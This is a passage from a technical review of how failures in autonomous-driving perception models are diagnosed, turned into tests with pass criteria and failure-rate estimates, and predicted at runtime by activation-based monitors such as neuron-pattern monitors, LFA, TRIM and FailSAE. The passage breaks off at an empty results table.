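Giving extra weight to the diagnosed regions raised the error on the targeted pixels by about a fifth for boundaries and 9% for walls and ceilings, compared with weighting the moved shapes. For boundaries, this cancelled almost all the benefit of retraining. Smaller weights did less harm but never helped reliably. In the training images, however, the error in the weighted boundary regions was 0.173, compared with 0.312 after ordinary retraining, so the model had apparently memorized those regions.

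This result is stronger evidence against the remedy than against the diagnosis. If many boundary errors are one or two pixels wide, heavy weights force the model to copy the sensor's own misplaced edges. Retraining with these weights reduced overall error from 0.0510 to 0.0486, while ordinary retraining, the control, reduced it to 0.0457. A developer who compared the weighted model only with the original would have taken the improvement as confirmation.

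### Changing one thing in a scene

Computer-generated scenes allow cleaner edits than photographs, because a program can swap one material or lamp and render the rest exactly as before. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine depth models this way in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*. They made 13,693 variations of 38 scenes containing objects such as chairs, desks and fish. Each variation changed one aspect of a scene.

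Changing the lighting or materials in a scene does not change the true depth, so any change in the prediction is the model's mistake. The researchers measured how much a model's error varied between versions of a scene. On average, this instability was 0.18 for lighting, 0.31 for a new material on the object and 0.37 for new materials throughout the scene. Rotating the camera about its own axis gave 0.42, and changing the zoom while moving the camera to keep the object the same size gave 0.55.

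Changing the lighting did less harm than changing the surface materials, despite strong shadows. But the lighting changes varied the number, strength, colour and type of light sources, which is a different problem from a low sun saturating the sensor. The material swaps were random, such as wood to metal, so they don't isolate the effect of plain surfaces either. A developer who suspects that plain surfaces cause the errors could render the same wall with its pattern fading in steps and see when the error rises.

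For real recordings, developers now use generative image editors, which can turn day into night or add a pedestrian. These editors can change more than the developer asked for. In *SparseWAM* (2026), a study of driving models, two people checked every edited image to see that the requested change was complete, that the road, the other road users and the viewpoint had stayed the same, and that the picture looked real. They rejected 1.82% of the edits.

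Other editors and stricter criteria give far worse figures. *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of edited roadside scenes, found that GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of attempts to remove a vehicle but only 76.7% of attempts to insert one. An inserted vehicle needs the right lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the ground. Most failures were local, so a test that measures only how much of the picture changed can easily miss them.

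Another way to test a suspected property is to generate many new images with and without it and let everything else vary. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) automates this with an agent built on a language model. The agent proposes a property that a vision model may rely on, has an image generator produce both sets of images, and compares the model's scores on them. If the scores don't differ enough, the agent revises the proposed property and tries again, usually stopping after two to four rounds. The researchers evaluated the agent on 130 models that they had deliberately built to rely on a known property, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches.

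The agent tested a YOLOv8 detector trained for driving and concluded that the detector relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. This is a useful warning, but generated streets with crosswalks may also differ from those without in their buildings, their lighting or how many people face the camera. Removing only the crosswalk from each picture and running the detector again would be a stronger test.

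### Paired edits in a driving model

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) at Purdue University used paired edits to find out what individual features respond to. They built a driving model that takes one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route instruction (left, right or straight). The model proposes 50 paths and picks the one with the best score. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 384 features on the model's activations just before that choice.

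Such a feature is easy to misname. If its top images all show red lights, it may respond to the lights or to the car standing still. To measure how much the images matter, the group ran each of 9,000 images with all three instructions and two motion histories, one stationary and one at about 6 metres a second. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from the image, the instruction and the motion history.

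The image alone accounted for 14.3%, and the image combined with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%, for example when an image mattered only on a left turn. The remaining two thirds came from the instruction and the motion, regardless of the image. These shares depend on the artificial mix of inputs, in which a third of all runs were left turns, so they may differ in ordinary driving. Even so, anyone who names this model's features from images alone ignores most of what drives them.

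The paired edits avoid this problem by changing the image while keeping the instruction and motion fixed. For each of 1,000 scenes, an object detector listed the objects in it, a vision-language model suggested a suitable edit, and an image editor made it. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one published pair, the red light strongly activated a few features and the planned path shrank to a full stop.

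Gagvani and colleagues also show edits that went wrong. In one image, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars, so any change in the features could have come from the missing cars. In another, it added a pedestrian on a pavement away from the car's path. They don't report how often such errors happened.

Next, they tested whether the features affect the driving. They increased one feature at a time, decoded the result back into the model and measured the planned braking. If a feature responds to red lights and the model uses it to stop, an edit that activates the feature and a direct increase should both lead to more braking. Among the features that responded most to the edits, the signs of the two effects matched in 61% of cases, compared with about half by chance. The group calls the agreement moderate, but the correlation between the two effects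 was weak, at 0.172, so the response to an edit explains only about 3% of the variation in the effect of increasing a feature directly.

They also measured how strongly the activation of each of 270 features correlated with braking in unedited recordings, then tested whether increasing the feature raised or lowered braking. The direction of the correlation matched the direction of the effect for 57% of features. The match was 60% for sideways movement and only 40% for path curvature. A developer who inferred a feature's effect from its correlation would therefore often get even the direction wrong.

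Features with strong associations did better than this suggests, at least for braking and sideways movement. The correlation between association and effect was 0.43 for braking and 0.69 for sideways movement. Some features were also reliable controls. For example, increasing feature 137 raised braking in all 64 scenes where the group tested it. But no car drove on these plans, even in simulation, so the study can't show how the interventions would affect several seconds of driving.

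### Information that a model holds but does not use

Like a feature's top images, a probe shows what a layer contains but not whether the model uses it. Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrated this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and passes information between them. They trained it to count black shapes on an empty background.

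Researchers used activation patching, running a model on two images, one with two shapes and one with a single shape, and copying the activations at one patch from one run into the other. If the count changes to that of the source image, the model uses what was in that patch. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from a patch containing a shape, yet copying the patch didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but copying the patch could change the answer from one to two.

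The task is far simpler than driving, and the patching covered only 20 image pairs. But the result is enough to rule out the common shortcut of judging whether glare affects the output by how accurately a probe detects it in a late layer.

A feature can also fire in a different part of the image from whatever caused it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced features in CLIP back to the parts of the image that activated them. One feature fired most strongly on a patch of floor, but the cause was spilled pills together with a frowning face elsewhere in the image. The researchers inspected the first 100 features in one late layer and judged that about 14 fired away from their cause. Early layers had few such features.

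To confirm the tracing, they started from a blank image and pasted in patches of the original. Pasting in the patches that the tracing had identified restored the feature's activation faster than pasting in the patches where the feature had fired. In a driving model, a glare feature could likewise fire on a piece of tarmac because the sun is at the top of the frame. A reviewer who saw only crops of the patches where it fired most strongly would mistake it for a road feature.

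### The traffic cone and the cyclist

Engineers can also change the scene itself. Researchers at Motional and MIT did this on a private test track in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2026). They tested a planner that receives a list of objects from the perception system, rather than camera images, and chooses among 146 possible paths.

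The planner's last layer normally turns the activations for each path into a score. The researchers replaced it with two parts. The first computes values for eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and was trained on labelled driving scenes. The second computes the path's score from those values alone, and was trained to make the same choices as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, driving performance changed by less than 1%. The concept values determine the choice because nothing else reaches the final score.

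During the tests, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed a peak in "approaching stopped vehicle" shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place again, with nearly the same speed and concept readings.

The car still stopped when the cone was removed, so the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. The evidence for the other explanation is less complete. The concept value fed into the decision, but its name is only as reliable as the classifier, whose average precision across all concepts was 23%. It is also unknown what the planner misidentified as a stopped vehicle.

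The cyclist case was more dangerous because the car appeared to behave correctly. It stopped for the cyclist every time, while the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner was not set up to receive cyclists as input and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate backup system had braked each time.

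MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* attributes the failure to a model not properly configured to detect the cyclist. According to the paper, the perception system did detect the cyclist, but the information never reached the planner. An engineer who assumed a detection failure would have collected pictures of cyclists, which would not have fixed the problem.

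The configuration and the planned paths provided the proof, which the low reading could not have done alone. The cyclist concept had an F1 score close to zero on held-out data, so if the classifier was bad, the reading would probably have stayed low even for a planner that did react to cyclists. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, says the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

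In a third case, the car stopped short of a passenger pickup zone. The driver suspected the zone, but the display indicated that nearby parked cars were the cause. When the driver moved the car away from them, the car set off again. This test used a simpler design in which the concepts run alongside the planner and don't affect its choice, so the evidence about the cause comes from moving the car. The move also changed the car's position relative to everything else, so this test isolates the cause less well than removing the cone did.

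### Checking a suspected glare failure

Suppose a search suggests that a camera-based detector misses vehicles because of low sun. The checks below start with those that take the least effort, so that a wrong explanation can be ruled out early. Several of them match the checklist at the end of Ali and colleagues' audit.

1. **Write down the claim and what would refute it.** "Low sun in the lens makes the detector miss vehicles it would otherwise find" is testable. "The detector struggles with difficult light" is not.

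2. **Label glare without using the detector.** Two people mark it in recordings that played no part in the search, without knowing which vehicles the detector missed. The time, place and direction of the camera also give the sun's position, which provides a second label that doesn't depend on the picture at all.

3. **Compare like with like.** Calculate the miss rate with and without glare for vehicles at similar distances, on similar roads and in similar traffic. Then check whether a single measurement, such as the share of saturated pixels, predicts the misses just as well. If it does, the more elaborate feature adds nothing.

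4. **Check the reference.** Look at a sample of the misses to make sure that the vehicles exist and that the boxes aren't merely a few pixels out of place.

5. **Add glare to clear pictures.** Removing it works badly, because an editor would have to invent the vehicle behind the saturated pixels. As a control, make an equally large change that isn't glare, such as a grey smear of the same shape. Suppose the detector finds 300 vehicles in the clear pictures, then loses 34 only with the glare and 4 only with the smear. If both changes were equally harmful, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests.

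6. **Change the light on a real camera.** Park a vehicle in front of the low sun and film it with and without a small shade that keeps direct sunlight off the lens but leaves the vehicle in view. This is the equivalent of removing the cone, and it includes the scattering and saturation that an image editor can only imitate.

7. **Intervene on the feature, if anyone plans to rely on it.** Copy the activations from a picture with glare into the run on the same picture without it, and see whether the vehicle disappears from the output. A developer who only wants more training pictures can skip this step.

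8. **Test the repair against other repairs.** Train one model with extra glare pictures, another with the same number of random pictures and a third with the same number of ordinary mistakes. Compare all three on glare from new drives, and on clear days as well.

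## Turning a discovered condition into a test

Suppose the checks confirm that a detector misses pale vehicles when a low sun is behind them, and the developer has twelve pictures of such misses. The pictures show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs or whether the next version of the detector fixes it. To find that out, the developer needs a fixed set of test cases and a rule for passing.

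### Defining the cases and setting some aside

In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) write each requirement as a precondition on the scene and a postcondition on the model's output. In one requirement, the precondition is a vehicle in the same lane less than 10 metres ahead, and the postcondition is that the car does not accelerate. For the glare test, the precondition could be a vehicle in the car's lane within 100 metres, and the postcondition that the detector reports it.

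The condition also needs limits that don't depend on the detector. The developer might require the sun to be less than 10° above the horizon and, as viewed from the camera, less than 15° from the vehicle, and the vehicle to be white, silver or cream. Someone has to decide in advance whether borderline cases count, such as a yellow van or a sun behind thin cloud. For comparison, the test set should also include dark vehicles in front of a low sun and pale vehicles in ordinary light.

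The developer can then use the sun's position to search the driving logs for more cases and have people label them. Before any retraining, the developer sets aside some of the drives for the test. Every edited or rendered copy of a picture has to go in the same set, training or test, as the original. The test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because each time the developer uses it to choose between two versions of the detector, the chosen version fits those particular pictures a little better. The developer therefore needs to add new drives from time to time.

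The size of the test set limits what a pass can show. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a detector has to pass all of 59 cases, and to show that it is below 1%, all of 299.

### A pass criterion based on stopping distance

A detector that finds a stationary truck only 20 metres ahead has found it too late for a car at motorway speed. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, build this into their pass criterion. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

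D = sr/3.6 + s²/(250f),

where s is the speed in kilometres an hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 miles an hour with a one-second reaction, D is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). At 100 kilometres an hour, the same formula gives 81 and 188 metres. A glare test for wet motorways therefore has to include vehicles well beyond 100 metres, where they cover few pixels.

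To pass one stop-sign test, the average confidence of five detectors had to reach 0.75 before the car came within stopping distance, and then stay at least that high. The second requirement matters because detectors can lose a sign they have already detected. In a real drive at about 10 miles an hour towards a sign partly hidden by a person, average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away. It recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6. Scoring each frame separately would have shown only a few misses among many successes, but a car could release its brakes during such a gap.

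Vassilev and colleagues varied the severity of conditions in CARLA, a driving simulator. They set cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height to three levels each and combined them with four degrees of obstruction, which gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Fog and sun height had the largest effects. A second round of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction. Small steps in severity help locate the point where detection begins to fail, but they quickly increase the number of scenarios. Ten levels instead of three would have required 400,000.

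The study provides little evidence about glare, however. The scenario it presents as severe sun glare puts the sun at −10°, below the horizon, which the researchers elsewhere treat as night. The stop sign in that scenario also had altered colours and texture. Average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40, the same as for a similarly altered sign under a high sun. CARLA also simplifies weather and produces no motion blur.

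### Editing one feature of a picture

Real recordings rarely cover every combination of sun height, distance and vehicle type, so developers also generate cases. SeFaR does this by editing pictures on which the model already meets a requirement. If x is such a picture and x′ the edited version, the model N has to satisfy

precondition(x′) ⇒ postcondition(N(x′)).

An image editor makes ten versions of each of 100 pictures, changing one feature and leaving the rest of the scene alone. When the model being tested fails on a version, a vision-language model compares that version with the original and lists the differences. A program groups similar descriptions, and the most common differences become the features to vary in the next round. One search began with the colour of the vehicle ahead and narrowed the problem to green, blue and teal, although teal was not on the researchers' original list.

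Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving model trained in CARLA, a detector for a NASA rover and a network that finds rocks in pictures from Mars. On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. Some of the results were:

| Feature changed | Required behaviour | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead becomes green | Don't accelerate | 39.7% |
| Vehicle ahead becomes a truck | Don't accelerate | 10.5% |
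| Vehicle ahead becomes a green truck | Don't accelerate | 25.5% |
| Lighting | Don't steer left | 29.1% |
| Traffic-light pole | Don't steer left | 26.7% |
| Lighting and traffic-light pole | Don't steer left | 51.3% |
| Dust storm on Mars | Detect big rocks | 2.4% |
| Sun glare on Mars | Detect big rocks | 0% |

The researchers conclude that combined changes make the model more vulnerable, but the evidence is mixed. If lighting and the pole caused failures independently, 1 − (1 − 0.291)(1 − 0.267), or 48%, of the combined tests would fail, which is close to the 51.3% the researchers measured. A green truck caused fewer failures than a green vehicle of any type. A developer therefore has to test low sun and pale paint together instead of estimating their combined effect from separate tests.

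The Martian glare result offers only limited reassurance, because the glare can't have hidden many of the big rocks. A vision-language model judged that they were still visible in 99.7% of the edited Mars pictures. A method that keeps the object recognisable will tend to leave out the glare that matters most on the road, which saturates pixels and erases part of the vehicle.

Across all three systems, 93.4% of the edited pictures still met the precondition. Classifiers with an average accuracy of about 95% made most of these judgements. In the worst case, where all the invalid pictures were among the failed tests, they would account for about 40% of the failures. When the researchers looked at pictures from the lowest-scoring group, though, they found valid ones that the classifiers had rejected. Still, people should check at least the pictures on which the model failed. The study also has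 no control in which the editor redraws a scene without changing a feature, so the editing itself may have caused some failures. Editing doesn't always cause failures, however, since changing the background caused none in the tests for four of the driving requirements.

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests driving planners on real street scenes into which an image-editing tool has inserted hazards such as a collapsed road surface. A vision-language model approved 3,181 of the 3,446 edited scenes, and human inspectors accepted 163 (97%) of a sample of 168 approved scenes. But the tool was instructed to leave the lighting unchanged, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how well such tools imitate a low sun.

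### Maps of failing inputs

A list of failing pictures may repeat the same failure many times. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) introduced a search that spreads the failures over a map instead. For the glare problem, the map's axes could be the height of the sun and the brightness of the vehicle. Each cell holds the worst case found so far for its combination of values.

The program picks a filled cell at random, changes its input slightly and works out which cell the new input belongs in. If that cell is empty, or its current input is further from failure, the new input takes the place. For a classifier, the distance from failure is

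m = (confidence in the right class) − (highest confidence in a wrong class).

The classifier is still correct on an input with m = 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. If a variation in the same cell has m = 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05, the classifier gets it wrong, and the variation replaces the first input.

On a simulated lane-keeping system, DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failures per run on average, depending on the axes, while an earlier tool found five. For each cell, the program calculates the share of inputs that failed. It marks a cell as dangerous if this share exceeds 80% and the lower end of its 95% interval exceeds 65%. A cell needs at least eight inputs to meet both thresholds, even if all of them fail. Because the search keeps altering inputs that were already close to failing, these shares don't measure how often the system would fail on the road.

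People had to choose the axes and find a way to measure each one. For handwritten digits, they dropped smoothness as an axis because no formula matched their ratings. DeepTheia, the 2026 successor described in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* by Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, instead uses the two directions in which a network's embeddings vary most. It varies photographs with an image generator. These axes have no names, and a rare property such as glare may not lie along either of them.

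In 78% of answers, human raters found four pictures from one cell more alike than four from different cells. This measures whether the groups are coherent, but not whether the pictures look real. The researchers assumed that a picture generated from a prompt containing the word "pizza" showed a pizza.

They also retrained an ImageNet classifier on half of the failing pictures. Its accuracy on the other half rose from zero to 51% or 63%, depending on which network supplied the axes. Both halves came from the same searches, so they may contain variations of the same photograph, which would make the gain look larger than it is. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from about 79% to 77%. Retraining with pictures from a simple prompt lowered this accuracy by about as much, so the retraining procedure is a more likely cause than the failing pictures.

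### Rendered scenes and guided search

Rendering gives a developer exact control over light, materials and viewpoint. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early general tool for this. A user supplies 3D models and lists the properties to vary, and the program renders combinations and records where a vision model fails. One classifier reliably recognised an orange at double zoom but failed at the same zoom against one sunlit mountain background. Testing zoom and background separately would have missed this weakness.

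The researchers then rebuilt some of the rendered scenes in a real room. For each object, they chose five scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, and photographed the same arrangements. The classifier's results on the rendering and the photograph matched in 85% of cases. With this even split, unrelated results would match half the time. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill, which suggests that renderings of a shiny car against the sun may also be less reliable.

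When there are too many combinations to render, a search can concentrate on the promising ones. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) looks for small patches of noise that make a camera-guided robot leave its track. It first measures which parts of the image most influence steering, across 51 representative images. The search then places patches mostly in those parts and keeps the patterns that change the steering most while altering the fewest pixels.

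In simulation, a median of 70% of the patterns from the guided search drove the robot off the track, compared with 54% for an unguided search and 57.5% for a similar search without the influence measurements. The guided search took about 1.6 times as long as the unguided one for the same number of attempts, so part of its advantage would disappear at equal running time.

Sohail and colleagues also tried 60 patterns on the real robot and compared each with two simulated runs.

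| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated robot left the track** | 58 | 3 |
| **Simulated robot stayed on it** | 28 | 31 |

Patterns that made the robot fail in simulation nearly always made it fail in reality (a precision of 0.95). But simulation found only two thirds of the real failures, and 28 of the 59 simulated runs that ended safely used patterns that made the real robot fail. The real track had tighter turns, which probably explains some of the difference. Noise patches also differ from glare, so the exact figures don't apply to glare. For a glare test, simulation is useful for choosing which cases to try on real cameras, but a simulated pass doesn't prove safety.

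### What glare adds to the overall failure rate

Suppose the developer now has 100 real glare cases from 100 different drives, and the detector fails on 30. With p = 0.3, n = 100 and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives the 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The result is about 22% to 40%.

To compare glare with everything else, the developer divides all driving into conditions that don't overlap. If condition c makes up a share πc of frames and the detector fails on a share rc of them, the overall failure rate is

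P(failure) = Σ πc rc.

Suppose glare occurs in 0.01% of frames and the detector fails on 0.1% of the others. Failures in glare then make up 0.0001 × 0.30 = 0.00003 of all frames, and other failures make up 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00100. Glare therefore causes about 3% of all failures, or between 2.2% and 3.8% over the interval for the detector's failure rate in glare. The true uncertainty is larger, because the frequency of glare is also an estimate and varies with latitude, season and route.

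The formula also shows how a repair can increase failures overall. If retraining lowers the failure rate in glare from 30% to 3%, it removes 0.000027 failures per frame. A rise from 0.100% to 0.103% in all other conditions would add slightly more than that. The risk is real, since retraining that emphasised a depth model's diagnosed failures left it less accurate than ordinary retraining did. So the retrained detector has to pass the ordinary tests as well as the glare test.

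### Why the pictures from the search can't supply the rate

The 30% is valid only if the 100 cases are typical of glare. The pictures that an activation search ranks highest are not typical, because strong glare usually produces higher scores than mild glare. Suppose 20% of glare frames are severe, and the detector fails on 90% of those and 15% of the mild ones. The true failure rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30%. If 80 of the search's top 100 pictures show severe glare, the detector will fail on about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 75% of them. A developer who used that figure would conclude that glare causes 7% of all failures instead of 3%. Pictures found by looking through the detector's errors would bias the estimate even more, because the detector failed on all of them.

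A random sample corrects this. The developer lists every stretch of driving in which the sun's position meets the definition, draws some at random without using the activation score, and labels every vehicle in them, whether or not the search returned it.

If labelling is expensive, the developer can deliberately oversample severe cases and correct for it afterwards. With 50 severe and 50 mild cases, the detector would fail on about 45 of the severe ones and 7 or 8 of the mild ones, a raw failure rate of about 52%. Weighting the two groups by their true shares, 0.2 and 0.8, gives an estimate of about 30%. The shares have to come from a random sample. The developer can also use that sample to estimate how common glare is, which can't be done from the search results because a filter's precision doesn't account for the cases it missed.

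### Counting harm as well as failures

Failures differ in their consequences, so count alone shouldn't decide which to repair first. A detector that loses a parked car for one frame usually finds it again in the next. Glare would rank low by count, at 3% of failures, but it can hide a vehicle for several seconds, and a car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 60 metres in three seconds.

The developer can add a factor hc for the chance that a failure leads to a crash:

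expected crashes per frame = Σ πc rc hc.

Suppose one in 20 glare failures leads to a crash, but only one in 1,000 other failures does. Glare then contributes 0.0001 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5 millionths to the crash rate, and everything else contributes about 1.0 millionth. Glare would cause 60% of the crashes despite causing only 3% of the failures. A fuller calculation would also weigh how severe each crash is likely to be. Because crashes are rare, a developer has to estimate the harm factors from simulation, near misses and accident records, which makes them the least certain part of the calculation.

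### Fix, restrict or monitor

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's design or performance falls short in some situation. In the standard, a triggering condition is a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Here the triggering condition is a low sun behind a pale vehicle. The underlying weakness might be a saturated sensor or a lack of training examples, and the hazardous behaviour is that the car fails to brake. If the detector misses only vehicles on the far side of a central barrier, the same light may never trigger a hazard.

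The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the developer designed the system for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Vassilev and colleagues describe several of their failed scenarios as far outside the ODD, but a condition that starts inside the ODD stays there even if the system fails in it. If the ODD includes driving towards a low sun, a failure in that condition is a known hazard that the developer has to deal with.

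The most direct response is to fix the system. The developer could retrain the detector, fit a camera that saturates less easily or add radar, and then repeat the test on the cases set aside. If the new version fails on 3 of 100, the interval for the failure rate is about 1% to 8%, clearly better than 22% to 40%. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm calculation and the level of risk the developer set as acceptable before the test.

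If no fix is good enough, the developer can restrict the system's use, for example by excluding roads that lead towards a sun less than 10° above the horizon. This affects only 0.01% of frames, but they are not spread evenly across drivers, and someone who commutes west at sunset could lose the system every clear evening for weeks. The car also has to detect the excluded condition early enough to warn the driver. It can calculate the sun's position from a clock and a map and give the warning before a bend, but it can't predict a reflection from a wet road this way.

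A developer may also conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep the condition in the ODD as a monitored hazard. ISO 21448 calls for monitoring to continue after release, since traffic, roads and software change. For glare, the developer could count missed and late detections in low sun across the fleet, compare their rate with the one predicted from the test, and decide in advance how large an excess would prompt a new review of the risk. Counting these failures requires a reference other than the detector's own output, such as radar or later frames.

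## Predicting failures while the system runs

Counting a detector's misses across the fleet helps improve the next version, but it doesn't help a driver whose current detector misses pale vehicles in low sun. That driver needs a warning while the detector is failing, or preferably before. Rahmani and colleagues call this online detection, as opposed to offline searches of recordings. Like a trigger classifier, the monitor that gives the warning can use activations that the car already computes.

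To prepare the monitor, the developer runs the finished detector on recorded images and saves the activations of one or more layers. The developer can store the range or pattern of activations that is normal for correct outputs or, with enough labelled errors, train a failure predictor on the activations. In the car, the monitor scores each new frame. If the score passes a threshold, the car slows down, relies more on another sensor or asks the driver to take over.

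### Storing what is normal

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early monitor that records each unit as 1 if its activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. For each class, it stores the resulting patterns for all training images that the network classified correctly. A new image passes if its pattern differs from a stored pattern for the predicted class in at most γ units. If 10110 is the only stored pattern, an image with the pattern 10010 passes when γ = 1 but triggers a warning when γ = 0.

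In one test, the network misread 119 of 10,000 handwritten digits. The percentages that Cheng and colleagues published correspond to these counts:

| Units allowed to differ (γ) | Images flagged | Errors among them | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

With γ = 2, nearly a third of the warnings were correct, although the system made errors on only 1.2% of the images. But 84% of the errors triggered no warning. For stop signs, Cheng and colleagues report that up to 54.5% of warnings were correct. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of 240 images, which would make this six correct warnings out of 11.

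Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store a range for each unit instead. In their small example, a class has activations between 0 and 0.04 in one unit and between 0.27 and 0.39 in another. An image that the network assigns to this class passes if its activations are (0.02, 0.35), but not if they are (0.20, 0.35).

With many units, normal images can easily fall outside the box. If each of 512 units independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving its range on a normal image, about 5% of normal images will trigger a warning. Enlarging the ranges reduces these false alarms, but then fewer unusual images trigger a warning. In one test on digits, enlarging them by 9% removed every false alarm.

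These monitors detect unfamiliar activations rather than errors, so they would miss a white truck that the perception model represents as sky. Henzinger and colleagues tested theirs mainly on classes the network had never learned, and they describe finding errors on familiar inputs as a separate task.

Later versions addressed parts of the problem. The monitor in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) guarantees that images similar enough to the training data never trigger a warning. On a small vehicle in a laboratory, it gave false alarms on 0.62% of normal inputs and warned much more often in the dark, at a construction site or on ice. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes a monitor that stores patterns from wrong decisions as well as correct ones. Still, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*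 (2023), an overview of the field, noted that the methods it covered gave little guidance on which layer to monitor or how to treat familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

### Learning from missed objects

Failure predictors, like those Rabiee and Biswas trained with a depth sensor, learn from a system's errors. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained one for camera-based object detectors. They ran two detectors on driving images that the detectors had not trained on, and labelled a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one vehicle or person. Their predictor takes the average activations of four layers and learns how much weight to give each. They compared it with a predictor that receives only the detector's confidence scores.

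| Detector and dataset | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, activations | Error frames missed, confidence | Error frames missed, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.912 | 18% | 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.842 | 31% | 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.805 | 42% | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.716 | 17% | 3% |

Activations ranked the frames better in all four cases, but on BDD100K, the larger and more varied dataset, the advantage was less than two percentage points. There, predictors that used only the last layer did slightly worse than confidence scores. The shares of missed error frames are less informative because they depend on the threshold. A predictor could also miss no errors by warning on every frame, and Keser and Knoll don't report false-alarm rates.

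Error frames were also common in this test. The published scores imply that Faster R-CNN missed at least one object in more than a third of the BDD100K frames. A frame counted as an error even if the detector missed only one small, distant car.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) does report false alarms. Its predictor monitors a lidar detector rather than a camera-based one, but uses activations in much the same way. It computes five statistics for each unit across all positions, including the average and the maximum, and analyses four frames together. A frame counts as an error only if the detector misses a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. By this definition, 918 of the 6,019 test frames (15%) were errors.

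Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used a single frame. To catch 95% of the error frames, it also had to flag 75.9% of the frames without errors. That is about 870 correct warnings and 3,870 false ones, so 18% of warnings were correct, compared with 15% for random warnings. With a threshold that caught half of the error frames, 27% of warnings would have been correct.

In this test, Yatbaz and colleagues also treated a frame as a likely failure if its highest confidence score was low. This method had an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, and so more chances of one high score. A missed object may also leave no box, and so no confidence score. The distance to the nearest normal training embeddings, the rarity measure from earlier, had an AUROC of 0.617, better than confidence but worse than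 the trained predictor.

### FailSAE

*FailSAE*, from September 2026, predicts failures from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It monitors CLIP, which classifies photographs by comparing them with the names of the possible classes. CLIP divides a photograph into patches, and the SAE converts each patch's activations into 49,152 features. The method averages each feature over all the patches, keeps the 300 features with the highest averages and sets the rest to zero. A five-layer network then predicts one of four outcomes: a correct answer, an ordinary error, an error caused by unfamiliar data or an error caused by a deliberate attack.

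Training has three stages:

1. Train the SAE in the usual way, without error labels.
2. Freeze the SAE and train the five-layer network on images labelled with the four outcomes.
3. Train both together, adding the loss for wrong predictions to the SAE's own loss, so that the features become more useful for predicting errors.

The table combines the three kinds of error into one. AUROC is given as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

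| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
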